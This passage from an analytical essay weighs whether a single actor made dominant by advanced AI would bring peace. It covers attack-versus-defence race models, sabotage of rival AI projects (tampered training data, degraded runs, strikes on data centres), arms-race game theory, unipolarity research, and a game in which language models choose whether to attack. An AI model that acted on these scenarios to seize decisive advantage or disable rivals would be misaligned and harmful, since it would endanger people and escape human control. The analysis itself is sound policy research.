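where the lag is how far the second system is behind. Suppose that the lag is 10 days, an attack takes 12 days to prepare and a defence takes 5. The first system attacks on day 12, but the second won't have a defence until day 15, so the first wins and the outcome is unipolar. If the attack took 20 days, the defence would be ready in time and the outcome would be multipolar.

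The leader always wins if defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag alone is longer than the attack time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use this to calculate a minimum probability of a unipolar outcome. In their first example, someone expects the lag to last months, an attack to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. That person might assign these probabilities:

| Order, from longest to shortest | Probability | Does the leader win? |
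| --- | --- | --- |
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Only if lag plus defence exceeds attack |

The first four rows add up to 0.92, which is therefore a lower bound on the probability of a unipolar outcome.

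Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's second example uses averages of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, with some random variation around each. They don't state a unit, but days would make sense. The second system needs about 18 days, counting the lag and the defence time, and the attack takes about 30, so the probability of a unipolar outcome is only about 0.003. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, a unipolar outcome is almost certain. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do argue provisionally that defence will take longer than attack and that the lag will be longer than the attack time. They rely partly on research on cybersecurity, where attackers tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, though defenders may gain it as investment grows.

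The simple model makes strong assumptions. There are two systems, each knows which is ahead, and the leader always attacks while the other always defends. Both take equally long to become capable, so the formula does not depend on how long that takes. A completed defence works forever, and an attack either succeeds completely or fails. Bostrom, by contrast, thinks speed matters. He imagines a project with a six-month lead whose AI takes nine months to reach the point where it mostly improves itself, and three more to become a strong superintelligence. The leader would then have a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI was mostly improving itself. If relative capability affects who wins, this acceleration could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

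Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein later let the systems choose whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 1 and leaving its rival alone at 0.5. If a failed attack is worth 0.4 because retaliation would be mild, attacking is better if its chance of success is above about 17 percent. If a failed attack is worth −1, the chance of success must be above 75 percent. Harsher retaliation therefore makes an attack less attractive. Having more rivals also makes it less attractive, because the leader has to defeat all of them. Uncertainty about who is ahead has the same effect, because a system that thinks it might be behind has more reason to defend itself.

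They also assume that the systems don't bargain, arguing that the leader would still gain from attacking after its rival had made concessions, which is the commitment problem again. But if the leader expected to gain a great deal from trade, it might keep an agreement, which would make a multipolar outcome more likely.

In this model the leader becomes dominant by attacking, so a high probability of a unipolar outcome is not evidence that dominance can come peacefully. The attack might be a nearly bloodless hack that disables a rival's software, or it might be the catastrophe that dominance was supposed to prevent. The model also leaves out retaliation by governments that have nuclear weapons and could strike back without an advanced AI system of their own. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think other models would suit a conflict between AI and humans better, since there is no natural way to define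 a human lag.

### How long a lead would have to last

The longer the lag, the less chance a rival has to defend itself in time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag to shrink as more projects compete, but think it could be long if capabilities advance in unpredictable jumps.

Whether a lead is long enough for the leader to become dominant depends on how long an attack takes. If the lag were 49 days and a defence took 3 days, a leader that needed 30 days to attack would win, but one that needed 90 would not. Disabling a single company's servers might take less than a month, but disabling a nuclear power's armed forces, including its submarines, would presumably take much longer.

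The gaps between public releases may be a poor guide to the lag that matters. Developers can use a model internally before they release it, so a gap between release dates may be longer or shorter than the real gap in capability. A developer close to a decisive advantage might stop releasing its best models. A company could also lead a public ranking of general capability without being any better at attacking its rivals. And when one American company overtakes another, the American lead over China doesn't change.

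Future leads may also be longer than past ones. If AI systems take over most AI research, a small advantage could grow quickly, as in Bostrom's example. So a secret government project might build up a long lead even if companies that compete in public keep overtaking one another. Theft shortens leads, since a rival that copies a finished model can catch up without repeating the research.

### Deterrence by sabotage

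Rivals that are falling behind could also try to slow the leader down. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would do this, and that the threat of it could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return.

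They reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, threatens other states whether or not it goes well. The rival could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and a state that expects this has little reason to start.

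Sabotage could begin covertly. Spies might bribe or threaten employees into tampering with the training data, or hackers might degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its owners expected. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. If covert sabotage failed, a state could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that a data centre depends on, then bomb the data centre itself, and in the worst case threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

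The leading AI power probably could not protect its data centres from rivals. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still sabotage it during construction or attack it later through hackers and insiders.

They raise the same objection to an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, a national programme like the one that built the atomic bomb. A commission that advises Congress on China had recommended something similar. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait for the project to succeed and then accept American orders. They expect such a project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

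If MAIM works as intended, there is no war, but nobody becomes dominant either. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls its own proposal a "Multipolar Strategy". If MAIM doesn't work, the sabotage is itself a form of conflict and might lead to a larger one. Either outcome counts against the idea of reaching dominance peacefully.

MAIM may not be stable, though. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents for sabotage, including Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyber operations against North Korea's, but says MAIM would be stable only if each side could see what the other was building and damage it. A state that could hide or harden its project might risk trying to become dominant. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would be left with only the threat of a missile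 strike, which would be dangerously unstable.

It's also unclear whether the states involved would think in the way deterrence requires. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a collection of arguments for and against the idea, starts with whether China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. A government that expected a smaller loss would have less reason to risk a war. The collection also notes that private companies make many of the key decisions about American AI, although Washington would probably take a larger role if China began sabotaging their projects. Until Washington did so, a threat aimed at the American government might not restrain the people running those projects.

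*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Supporters and critics of such threats disagree about how to respond to a bid for dominance, but neither group expects rivals to welcome one.

### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but argue that such states would see a rival's project as a reason for war.

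The main worry is that seeking a decisive advantage would threaten nuclear deterrence. The United States might win a war with China, but it would not risk losing a major city to do so. A decisive advantage would therefore have to make Chinese retaliation impossible. China and Russia could foresee this and attack the data centres and chip factories first. They might hope to keep the attack limited, perhaps by using conventional or cyber weapons, and prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity.

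Katzke and Futerman describe three ways in which the leader could avoid a serious risk of war, and find problems with all of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they wouldn't be racing either, and the leader would have no reason to hurry.
- It might hide how far it had got. That would be hard, because a project on this scale needs large buildings, a great deal of electricity and many researchers, and spies got into even the original Manhattan Project.
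- Its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. But this requires a close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The United States gains little by being first if China can steal the research, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

In support of this, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game by Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the players who were behind regularly started direct military conflicts. Players in a game don't face real retaliation, so the result is suggestive at best. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a race would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that even a controlled superintelligence would threaten democracy in the country that built it.

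Racing could still be rational for a state that expects its rival to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. An agreement would change their minds only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

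Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is possible because the race is a trust dilemma. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 10 rather than 2, and if the rival races, racing yields 1 rather than 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing would be better whatever the other state did.

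If q is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). Holding back is better if q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. On these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival, and inspections wouldn't have to be perfect.

But the result depends heavily on what the winner of a one-sided race would get. If that were 9 instead of 2, each state would need to be at least 50 percent confident that the other was holding back. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and trust would no longer help. Katzke and Futerman use a low figure because they think even the winner would face war, loss of control and political upheaval. Advocates of racing think the prize is larger and the dangers smaller. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses a series of game models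 of the race and also finds that shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

### A lead too large to resist

People who favour a race reply that rivals may not resist with a preventive war if the lead is large enough or comes quickly enough. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who predicts that states that have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If the democracies' lead were overwhelming, attacking them would be pointless.

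Powell's model partly supports this reply. With the same costs and weight on the future as before, a rival that expects to have no chance of winning later attacks only if its chance of winning now is above 0.38. A rival whose chance is 0.2 can expect 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 from war, compared with up to 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 from peace, so it should take a deal. Preventive war is most tempting for a rival that is still strong but expects to become weak. An actor that got through this period before anyone could react might become dominant without a fight.

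There is also some historical evidence that states can tolerate a rival's rise. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It attacked neither country, and both became nuclear powers. But neither was about to make the United States defenceless, as a superintelligent rival might.

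A rival also doesn't need to be able to win a war to disrupt an AI project, and it has more reason to try if it would lose little by doing so. Suppose that each side would lose only 0.02 of the prize instead of 0.1. A rival that expected no chance later would then act if its chance of success now were above about 0.24. A state that would certainly lose a conventional war could still have a much better chance than that of wrecking a training run, although it would gain only time, not the whole prize.

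Nuclear weapons make a safe lead even harder to achieve. A state with a few surviving nuclear missiles can do terrible damage however far behind it is in AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. In the second case, even a very large lead in AI would not make one actor so dominant that nobody dared to attack it.

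Trying to win quickly also raises the risk of losing control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that a slow rise gives rivals time to intervene, so a decisive advantage would probably require very fast progress. But the faster AI improves, the less time its developers have to make sure they can control it. By moving fast, a leader could reduce the risk of a preventive war but still end up with an AI system that fought everyone.

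### How much war risk a bid can bear

The break-even rule makes it possible to say how likely a war would have to be before the attempt to become dominant was no longer worthwhile. In the earlier illustration, dominance cut the probability of a catastrophic conflict from 20 percent to 5 percent. Suppose that a bid for dominance succeeds 60 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the 20 percent risk in place. If the bid could never start a war, the total risk would be

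0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%.

Let w be the probability that the bid itself starts a catastrophic war. The total risk is then w + (1 − w) × 0.11, which reaches the original 20 percent when w is about 10 percent. If w is higher than that, the bid increases the total risk, so it is the worse choice even for someone who cares only about avoiding conflict. At 15 percent, for example, the total risk is about 24 percent.

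A better chance of success helps less than one might expect:

| Chance that the bid succeeds | Highest acceptable chance of starting a war | Total risk if that chance is 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 5% | 28% |
| 60% | 10% | 24% |
| 90% | 14% | 21% |
| 100% | 16% | 19% |

These figures assume that a war over the bid would be as bad as the conflicts that dominance would prevent. If it were only half as bad, perhaps because it ended after a few data centres were destroyed, the acceptable chance of starting one would be about 23 percent for a bid with a 60 percent chance of success. The acceptable chance also rises if somebody else is likely to try for dominance anyway. If that raised the risk of conflict from doing nothing to 30 percent, and a failed bid left it there, the acceptable chance would be about 18 percent, even with the war counted as equally bad. The likelihood of a rival bid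 is the strongest reason a state afraid of conflict could have for racing, but its rival can reason the same way, and each bid then makes the other more dangerous.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of w. It could be low if dominance came from slow economic growth whose gains the leader shared, or if it came too suddenly for rivals to respond. For an open race to build an AI that could disarm nuclear powers, a figure below 10 percent seems optimistic, since the race would give those powers a motive to attack and time to do it.

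## Is a world with one dominant power more peaceful?

Even if one actor became dominant without a catastrophic war, it could still fight weaker actors, and they could fight each other. Political scientists have argued for decades about which distribution of power leads to the fewest wars. Their evidence comes from states, and less of it concerns a single dominant power than one might expect. Clifton cites three works when he doubts that a unipolar outcome is simply safer, but they are mainly about whether two great powers keep the peace better than several.

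### Two great powers or several

Deutsch and Singer (1964) expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the world moved from two great powers towards many. When there are only two, every dispute sets the same camps against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. When there are several, an opponent on one issue may be a partner on the next. A power with four rivals also cannot watch each of them as closely as it could watch a single one. Deutsch and Singer thought this would make arms races less likely, because in an arms race each side responds closely to what the other builds.

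Kenneth Waltz, in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, also from 1964, thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several. As Wayman explains in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), Waltz expected a state with many rivals to misjudge them more often, so he counted divided attention as a danger. He also thought two superpowers could restrain their own allies. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States could make them stop because its security did not depend on them. Waltz (2000) later wrote that competition among several powers is more complicated because states' relative strength is uncertain. In Fearon's model, such uncertainty is one of the things that can make bargaining fail.

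Alliances among several great powers can fail in two opposite ways, which Christensen and Snyder describe in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990). If states think that attacking is easier than defending, they tie themselves tightly to their allies, because an ally's quick defeat would leave them exposed. One reckless ally can then drag the rest into a war, as Austria-Hungary did in 1914. If states think that defending is easier, they leave the fighting to others, whom they expect to hold out, as Hitler's opponents did in the 1930s. Waltz notes in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* that many historians blame the First World War on two closely balanced coalitions, and the Second on the failure of some states to combine. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacking to be easier than defending in conflicts between AI systems. If they are right, and AI powers form alliances,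 the pattern of 1914 would be the greater worry.

Even if two great powers are safer than five, it doesn't follow that one is safer still, because nobody in a world with one great power can resist the strongest actor. Deutsch and Singer defined a stable system partly as one in which no single nation becomes dominant, so by their definition even a bloodless takeover of the world would be a failure of stability. Monteiro points out in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that Waltz took two to be the smallest possible number of great powers among independent states. A distribution of power can also last for a long time and still produce many wars, and Waltz came to regret having treated "stability" and "peace" as the same thing.

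### What the statistics show

Wayman tested some of these ideas on the major powers between 1816 and 1965, using the Correlates of War, a database of wars and of the resources states had for fighting them. He treated the distribution of power separately from the pattern of alliances, because the two can differ. During the Second World War there were several great powers but only two camps. By the early 1970s there were still two superpowers, but the camps around them had loosened.

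He found that in both the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power. When alliances formed two tight camps, wars were more likely in the twentieth century, but the nineteenth-century data seemed to show otherwise. So Waltz may have been right about power, and Deutsch and Singer about alliances. These correlations don't show that the distribution of power caused the difference.

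Other studies of similar data have less consistent results. In 1972, Singer, Bremer and Stuckey found that a greater concentration of power among the major powers was associated with more war in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. In 1992, Mansfield found that wars involving major powers were most common at intermediate levels of concentration. If Mansfield is right, a world that moves from rough equality towards dominance might become more dangerous before it becomes safer. But these studies covered periods with at least two great powers, so using them to predict what happens with only one is extrapolation.

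### Hegemonic stability theory and Keohane's reply

Hegemonic stability theory concerns a single leading power. The economist Charles Kindleberger gave an early version of it in his history of the Great Depression. He argued that the slump was so deep partly because Britain could no longer keep markets open and lend to countries in crisis, while the United States could have done so but was unwilling.

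For example, suppose that keeping order costs 10 a year and brings benefits worth 30, which states share in proportion to their size. A state that makes up half of the system gains 15, so it will pay the whole cost itself and still be 5 better off. If there are ten equal states, each gains only 3. None will pay 10 alone, and each would like the others to pay, so order may collapse even though its benefits are three times its cost.

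In reply, Robert Keohane agreed in *After Hegemony* (1984) that a dominant state can make it easier to set up international institutions, but denied that cooperation has to end when its dominance does. Institutions make negotiation easier and help states find out who is keeping their promises, and they are easier to maintain than to create. In the example, each of the ten states could contribute 1 and gain 3, and an institution that revealed who had not contributed would let the others withhold their own contributions in response. When Keohane wrote, the American economic lead had shrunk, but the rich countries were still cooperating on trade and finance.

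If Keohane's argument applied to AI, a period of dominance might be useful for setting up rules, but nobody would need to stay dominant to maintain them. However, Keohane was writing mainly about economic cooperation among wealthy capitalist states with many common interests. A government that fails to notice a broken tariff agreement can retaliate a year later, but it may be unable to respond if it misses preparations for a disabling attack. His argument is therefore most convincing for agreements whose violations are easy to see and not immediately fatal.

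### Wohlforth's peace and Monteiro's wars

Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that American dominance after the Soviet collapse would be both durable and peaceful, although many scholars expected it to be brief and full of conflict. The United States was so far ahead that no other state could hope to win a war or a long rivalry against it, so none would compete for world leadership. Other states would be better off siding with the Americans than opposing them. The United States would also be able and motivated to calm local disputes between major powers, because once it took a side, there would be no doubt about who would win.

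Monteiro accepts much of this. Great powers cannot go to war with each other when there is only one, but he remarks that this is nearly true by definition, because the world would no longer be unipolar if another state could fight the United States on equal terms. He thinks Wohlforth overlooked the wars that remain possible. To show which wars those are, he divides the other states into major powers, which cannot match the dominant state but can deter it from attacking, and minor powers, which cannot deter it. Russia, China and North Korea are major powers because they can deter it with nuclear weapons.

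A minor power in the Cold War could often find protection. If the United States threatened a Soviet ally, it risked a confrontation with the Soviet Union, which both superpowers had strong reasons to avoid. In a unipolar world, no other great power can act as a sponsor. Some minor powers will give in to the dominant power, but others would lose so much by giving in that they resist even though they are likely to be defeated.

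What happens next depends on what the dominant state is trying to do, and Monteiro considers three strategies:

- **Defending the status quo.** Other states cannot be sure how firmly the dominant state will defend existing borders and alliances, or whether it will always be content with them. Some minor powers build up their weapons as a precaution, and others try to make small gains that they hope it will tolerate. If it objects, either can lead to war.
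- **Changing the status quo in its own favour.** This also sets the dominant state against minor powers that refuse to go along. Monteiro gives American policy in the Middle East between late 2001 and 2005 as an example.
- **Disengaging from the rest of the world.** The dominant state then fights less, but it no longer stops major powers from fighting each other.

He expects a newly dominant state to start with one of the first two strategies, because it has inherited alliances and few others can restrain it. It may disengage later if the costs of its wars rise and opposition grows at home.

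Wohlforth also thought that the main danger to the unipolar peace was an American failure to stay involved. Both scholars think that a dominant state can prevent wars among the major powers, but only if it chooses to, and being dominant doesn't guarantee that it will.

### Counting the wars

Monteiro supports his case with a count of interstate wars that involved great powers, again using the Correlates of War. His unit is the great-power year, which is one great power existing for one year, so a year with six great powers counts as six. The last row of the table, calculated from his figures, gives the number of wars per calendar year.

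| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–1989 | One, 1990–2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

By Monteiro's measures, the unipolar period is by far the most warlike. The sole great power spent 59 percent of its time at war, compared with 18 percent for a typical great power when there were several. But these measures describe individual great powers rather than the world as a whole. Before 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so a war somewhere was more likely in any given year even though each of them was at war less often. Per calendar year, wars involving great powers began less often with one great power than with several, but more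 often than with two.

Reviewing Monteiro's article, Wohlforth (2012) called it brilliant but rejected its claim about how peaceful the period had been. He wrote that the years since 1990 had been the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed, or the chance that any one person would die in organized violence. He called Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan.'" The dates support this description, since Afghanistan and Iraq account for 11 of the 13 years of war, and Kuwait and Kosovo for one each. Without the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the United States would have been at war for 9 percent of the period.

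Monteiro's theory is about why a dominant state gets into wars like those two, but Wohlforth doubts that it explains most of the fighting. Both wars soon turned into struggles between insurgents and a recognized government with American support, which caused well over 90 percent of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. A theory about how states respond to a dominant state doesn't obviously explain an insurgency. Wohlforth also questions how much alliances used to protect minor powers, since superpower sponsors may have made many regional wars deadlier.

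He conceded two of Monteiro's criticisms, that his own 1999 argument was incomplete without the American decision to provide security abroad and that it covered only conflict between major powers. Monteiro doubts that anyone can tell how much of the fall in war deaths is due to dominance, partly because the United States has spent heavily on a military that keeps casualties low. In his 2014 book *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, Monteiro still expects that American dominance could last but will produce frequent conflict.

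Someone who wants to avoid the worst conflicts should care more about the size of wars than their number. Suppose a world with several great powers has a 1 percent chance each year of a great-power war, and that such a war is 100 times as destructive as a war against a minor power. If a war against a minor power counts as 1 unit of loss, the expected loss is 1 unit a year, even if that world has no small wars. If a dominant actor prevents the great-power war but begins a small one in 18 percent of years, the expected loss is 0.18 units a year. On these figures, one could accept Monteiro's count and still agree with Wohlforth.

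The comparison changes if weak actors can do great damage. Suppose each of those small wars were a tenth as bad as a great-power war, because a desperate minor power released an engineered disease or carried out some other terrible threat. The expected loss in the unipolar world would then be 1.8 units a year, and dominance would make things worse. A weak actor with no hope of winning may find such threats especially attractive, since they may be its only way to deter a much stronger one.

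### Why a much stronger side may still fight

The wars Monteiro describes are hard to explain with Fearon's model. In the earlier illustration, there was no war because a side with only a 5 percent chance of winning gave up the whole prize. But that illustration left out the possibility that dominance also means war does little damage to the dominant actor.

Suppose that A would win a war with probability 0.95 and thinks B's losses from fighting are equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1 of the prize. The lower figure might fit a government that expects to fall anyway if it surrenders. A determined B, with losses of 0.01, would accept demands for up to 0.96 of the prize, while a reluctant B, with losses of 0.1, would give up all of it rather than fight.

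If war does 0.1 of damage to A, fighting is worth 0.85 to A. Demanding everything carries a 50 percent chance of war, so it brings A either 1 or 0.85, an average of 0.925. A does better to demand 0.96 and be sure of peace. If the damage is only 0.01, fighting is worth 0.94 and demanding everything brings an average of 0.97, so A prefers to take the risk. A prefers to demand everything whenever the damage is below 0.03.

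In this model, A's opponent losing a sponsor has the same effect as A getting better weapons. Attacking a Soviet ally was risky because the Soviet Union might respond, and that risk disappeared after 1991. An actor that fought with software and autonomous weapons might lose even less in a war. It could then be careless about provoking weak opponents, even if it had no particular wish to fight them. The resulting wars might be short and one-sided, but their number would depend largely on how much the dominant actor demanded.

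### How far the record of states applies to AI

The evidence about unipolar worlds is very limited. Monteiro's data contain only one unipolar system, 22 years of American dominance, and he says this period is too short to test theories of this kind. The Cold War is the only bipolar system in his data, and nuclear weapons may explain why the superpowers never fought each other directly. Wohlforth thinks dominance permitted the American interventions but did not dictate them, so the numbers might have been quite different under other presidents.

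American dominance was also limited. Monteiro lists eight other nuclear powers that could deter the United States, so peace with them resulted partly from deterrence rather than dominance. He says his theory would not apply to a hegemon that controlled how every other state behaved abroad.

If an AI system let its owner disarm every rival, the result would be closer to that hegemon, or to Bostrom's singleton, than to the United States in the 1990s. Monteiro's record of small wars would then be weak evidence about how peaceful such a world would be, because minor powers might be unable to fight at all. Wohlforth's record of peace would be equally weak evidence. But a company or state that was merely well ahead in AI would still face nuclear powers and minor powers that resisted it, and might go to war as often as the United States did.

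AI could also weaken the pressures that lead dominant states to disengage. The United States withdrew from Somalia in 1994 after losing soldiers there, and then largely left Africa alone. A state whose forces were mostly machines could stay involved longer. That might help it keep other powers from fighting, which is what Wohlforth wanted, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to end its own wars.

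Peace under a dominant power might not last as long as the argument for dominance requires. Scholars disagree about whether the United States is still the only superpower. A dominant actor in decline has the same motive for preventive war that its rivals had during its rise. So Clifton's remark that conflict becomes less likely once an actor has achieved dominance applies only while that dominance is secure.

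### Language models in a game of attack or wait

Experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems because researchers can change one condition and repeat the game many times. Chupilkin (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

In each period of the game, every player secretly chooses to attack or do nothing. If anyone attacks, the game ends. The prompts ranked the outcomes for a player in words, without numerical payoffs: the best is to attack while the others do nothing, the second best is peace, the third is a war in which everyone attacks, and the worst is to do nothing and be attacked. Attacking is therefore the better choice in any single period, whatever the others do, but it rules out further peaceful periods.

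Every game stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked, but in the basic version the players knew only that the number of periods was unknown. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time. He added a third player, let two players send public messages, or told two players that there would be exactly ten periods. Each model played each version 20 times, which makes 320 games. The share of games that ended in war was as follows, with the figures for individual models worked out from the differences he reports:

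| Model | Two players | Three players | Two players with messages | Two players, known end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 30% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 42.5% | 100% |

A third player made war more likely for every model, and a larger share of wars began with more than one attacker. Both players attacked at once in about half of the wars in the basic two-player game. In the three-player game, 51 of 65 wars began with more than one attacker, including 33 in which all three attacked.

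Part of the increase arises because, if one attack is enough to start a war, three players have more chances to start it than two. Suppose a two-player game stays peaceful with probability P and the players choose independently. Each then holds back with probability √P, and all three players in a larger game hold back with probability P^1.5. For the pooled figure of 35 percent peace, this gives peace in about 21 percent of three-player games and war in about 79 percent, very close to the 81.3 percent that Chupilkin found.

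But pooling four very different models exaggerates the effect of simply having more players who could attack. Claude Sonnet never attacked in the basic game, so adding a third player who behaved the same way would still produce no wars. Doing the calculation for each model separately and averaging the results predicts war in about 71 percent of games, so the number of players alone explains roughly a third of the increase. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which went from no wars to 6 in 20 games. If the third player had made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. Something about having two other players to trust seems to have changed Sonnet's choices, though 20 games is a small sample.

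The models also had to explain their choices privately. With three players, 34 percent of these explanations were mainly about protecting oneself or striking first, compared with 28 percent in the basic game. Chupilkin warns against treating the explanations as reliable evidence of how a model decides. The models also had little to learn from during the game, since 51 of the 52 wars in the basic game began in the first period, before anyone had done anything.

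Sending messages reduced war by 22.5 percentage points, while going from three players to two reduced it by 16.3. GPT-5 sometimes used its messages to propose rules, such as a promise to announce any attack one round ahead. The messages were not binding, and most wars that still broke out had a single attacker. Even so, two equal players in this game were considerably more peaceful when they could talk.

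The experiment provides no direct evidence about dominance, because it had no dominant player. All the players had the same options, an attack always ended the game, and nobody could survive an attack or punish the attacker. It compared two equal powers with three, as Deutsch, Singer and Waltz did. A test of dominance would need one player strong enough to win a war or penalize whoever started it, and a record of what that player did to the others. Chupilkin describes his contribution as mainly methodological and does not claim that states would behave like his models. The models he names date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

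An older experiment did allow a central authority to emerge. In *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), Dai and colleagues placed language-model agents in a simulated world where they had to obtain food and could rob one another. The agents fought at first, then submitted to a single sovereign, after which their community became peaceful. This result should be treated with caution because it matches Hobbes's account of how states arise. Language models are trained on a good deal of text about Hobbes, so the agents may have been repeating that account.

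### Conflict inside the dominant actor

A power that no outsider could resist might still fall into civil war. Hobbes published *Leviathan* at the end of the English civil wars, in which a king and his parliament had fought over who was sovereign. Two centuries later, the Taiping Rebellion in China killed some 20 million people by common estimates, far more than any war between states in that century. Monteiro counts only wars between states. If all the world's states merged into one, every later war would be a civil war, and a count like his would include none of them.

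Control of a dominant actor would be exceptionally valuable. A faction that seizes one of five equal powers gets a fifth of the world's power and still has four rivals, whereas seizing a dominant actor would give it nearly everything. Control is also hard to share, because generals, ministers or company directors face the same commitment problem as states, which is that whoever gains control can go back on any promise to share it. Succession adds to the danger, since a ruler's death may open the contest for control to everyone at once. After Alexander the Great died, his generals fought one another for decades over his empire.

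A civil war would also do more damage in a unipolar world. Suppose that each of five equal powers has a 0.2 percent chance per year of a civil war that destroys a fifth of the world. The expected loss is 5 × 0.2% × 1/5, or 0.2 percent of the world a year. A single dominant power with the same chance of civil war has the same expected loss, but its war would destroy everything. The chance of that is 0.2 percent a year, or about 18 percent over a century, whereas the chance that all five powers collapse independently in the same year is negligible. A well-run dominant power might have a much lower risk of civil war, especially if people had a peaceful way to replace its leaders.

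A dominant actor might also depend on many copies of one AI model. Even if the copies shared a goal at first, they can diverge. Their owner might train some of them further for particular jobs or give them different instructions, and an enemy might tamper with a few. An updated version might also have different goals from the old one.

Even perfect copies can have conflicting goals. If each copy wants resources for itself, the two want different things, just as identical twins might both want to inherit the same house. Chupilkin's games are a small example. He ran each model separately, so GPT-5 played against GPT-5, and its copies still attacked in 95 percent of the basic games. The prompt gave each copy a separate interest but did not say who the other player was. A model that knew it was facing its own copy might hold back, reasoning that the copy would probably make the same choice.

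A single owner can inspect all its AI systems, retrain the ones whose goals have drifted and shut down any that it no longer trusts. Rival states cannot do this to each other's systems, so conflict between AI systems may be easier to prevent inside a dominant actor than between equals. But whoever has the authority to inspect and retrain the systems controls the dominant actor's power, and its human factions would fight over that authority.

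## What are the dangers of a peace kept by one dominant actor?

Even if a dominant actor prevented every later war, including civil war, it would still have power over everyone it protected. The last of the five premises is that the harms of this power do not outweigh the gain from peace. Philosophers were arguing about a version of this premise within forty years of the publication of *Leviathan*.

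### Locke, Kant and Pettit on absolute power

Locke, in *Second Treatise of Civil Government* (1690), agrees with Hobbes that people need a common authority to settle their disputes, but he argues that an absolute ruler isn't one. Such a ruler makes and enforces the law, so a subject he robs has no judge to appeal to, and the two are still in the state of nature. The subject is worse off than someone with no government, because he has lost even the right to defend himself against a man "corrupted with flattery, and armed with power". Locke compares people who submit to an absolute ruler for protection from each other to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by lions".

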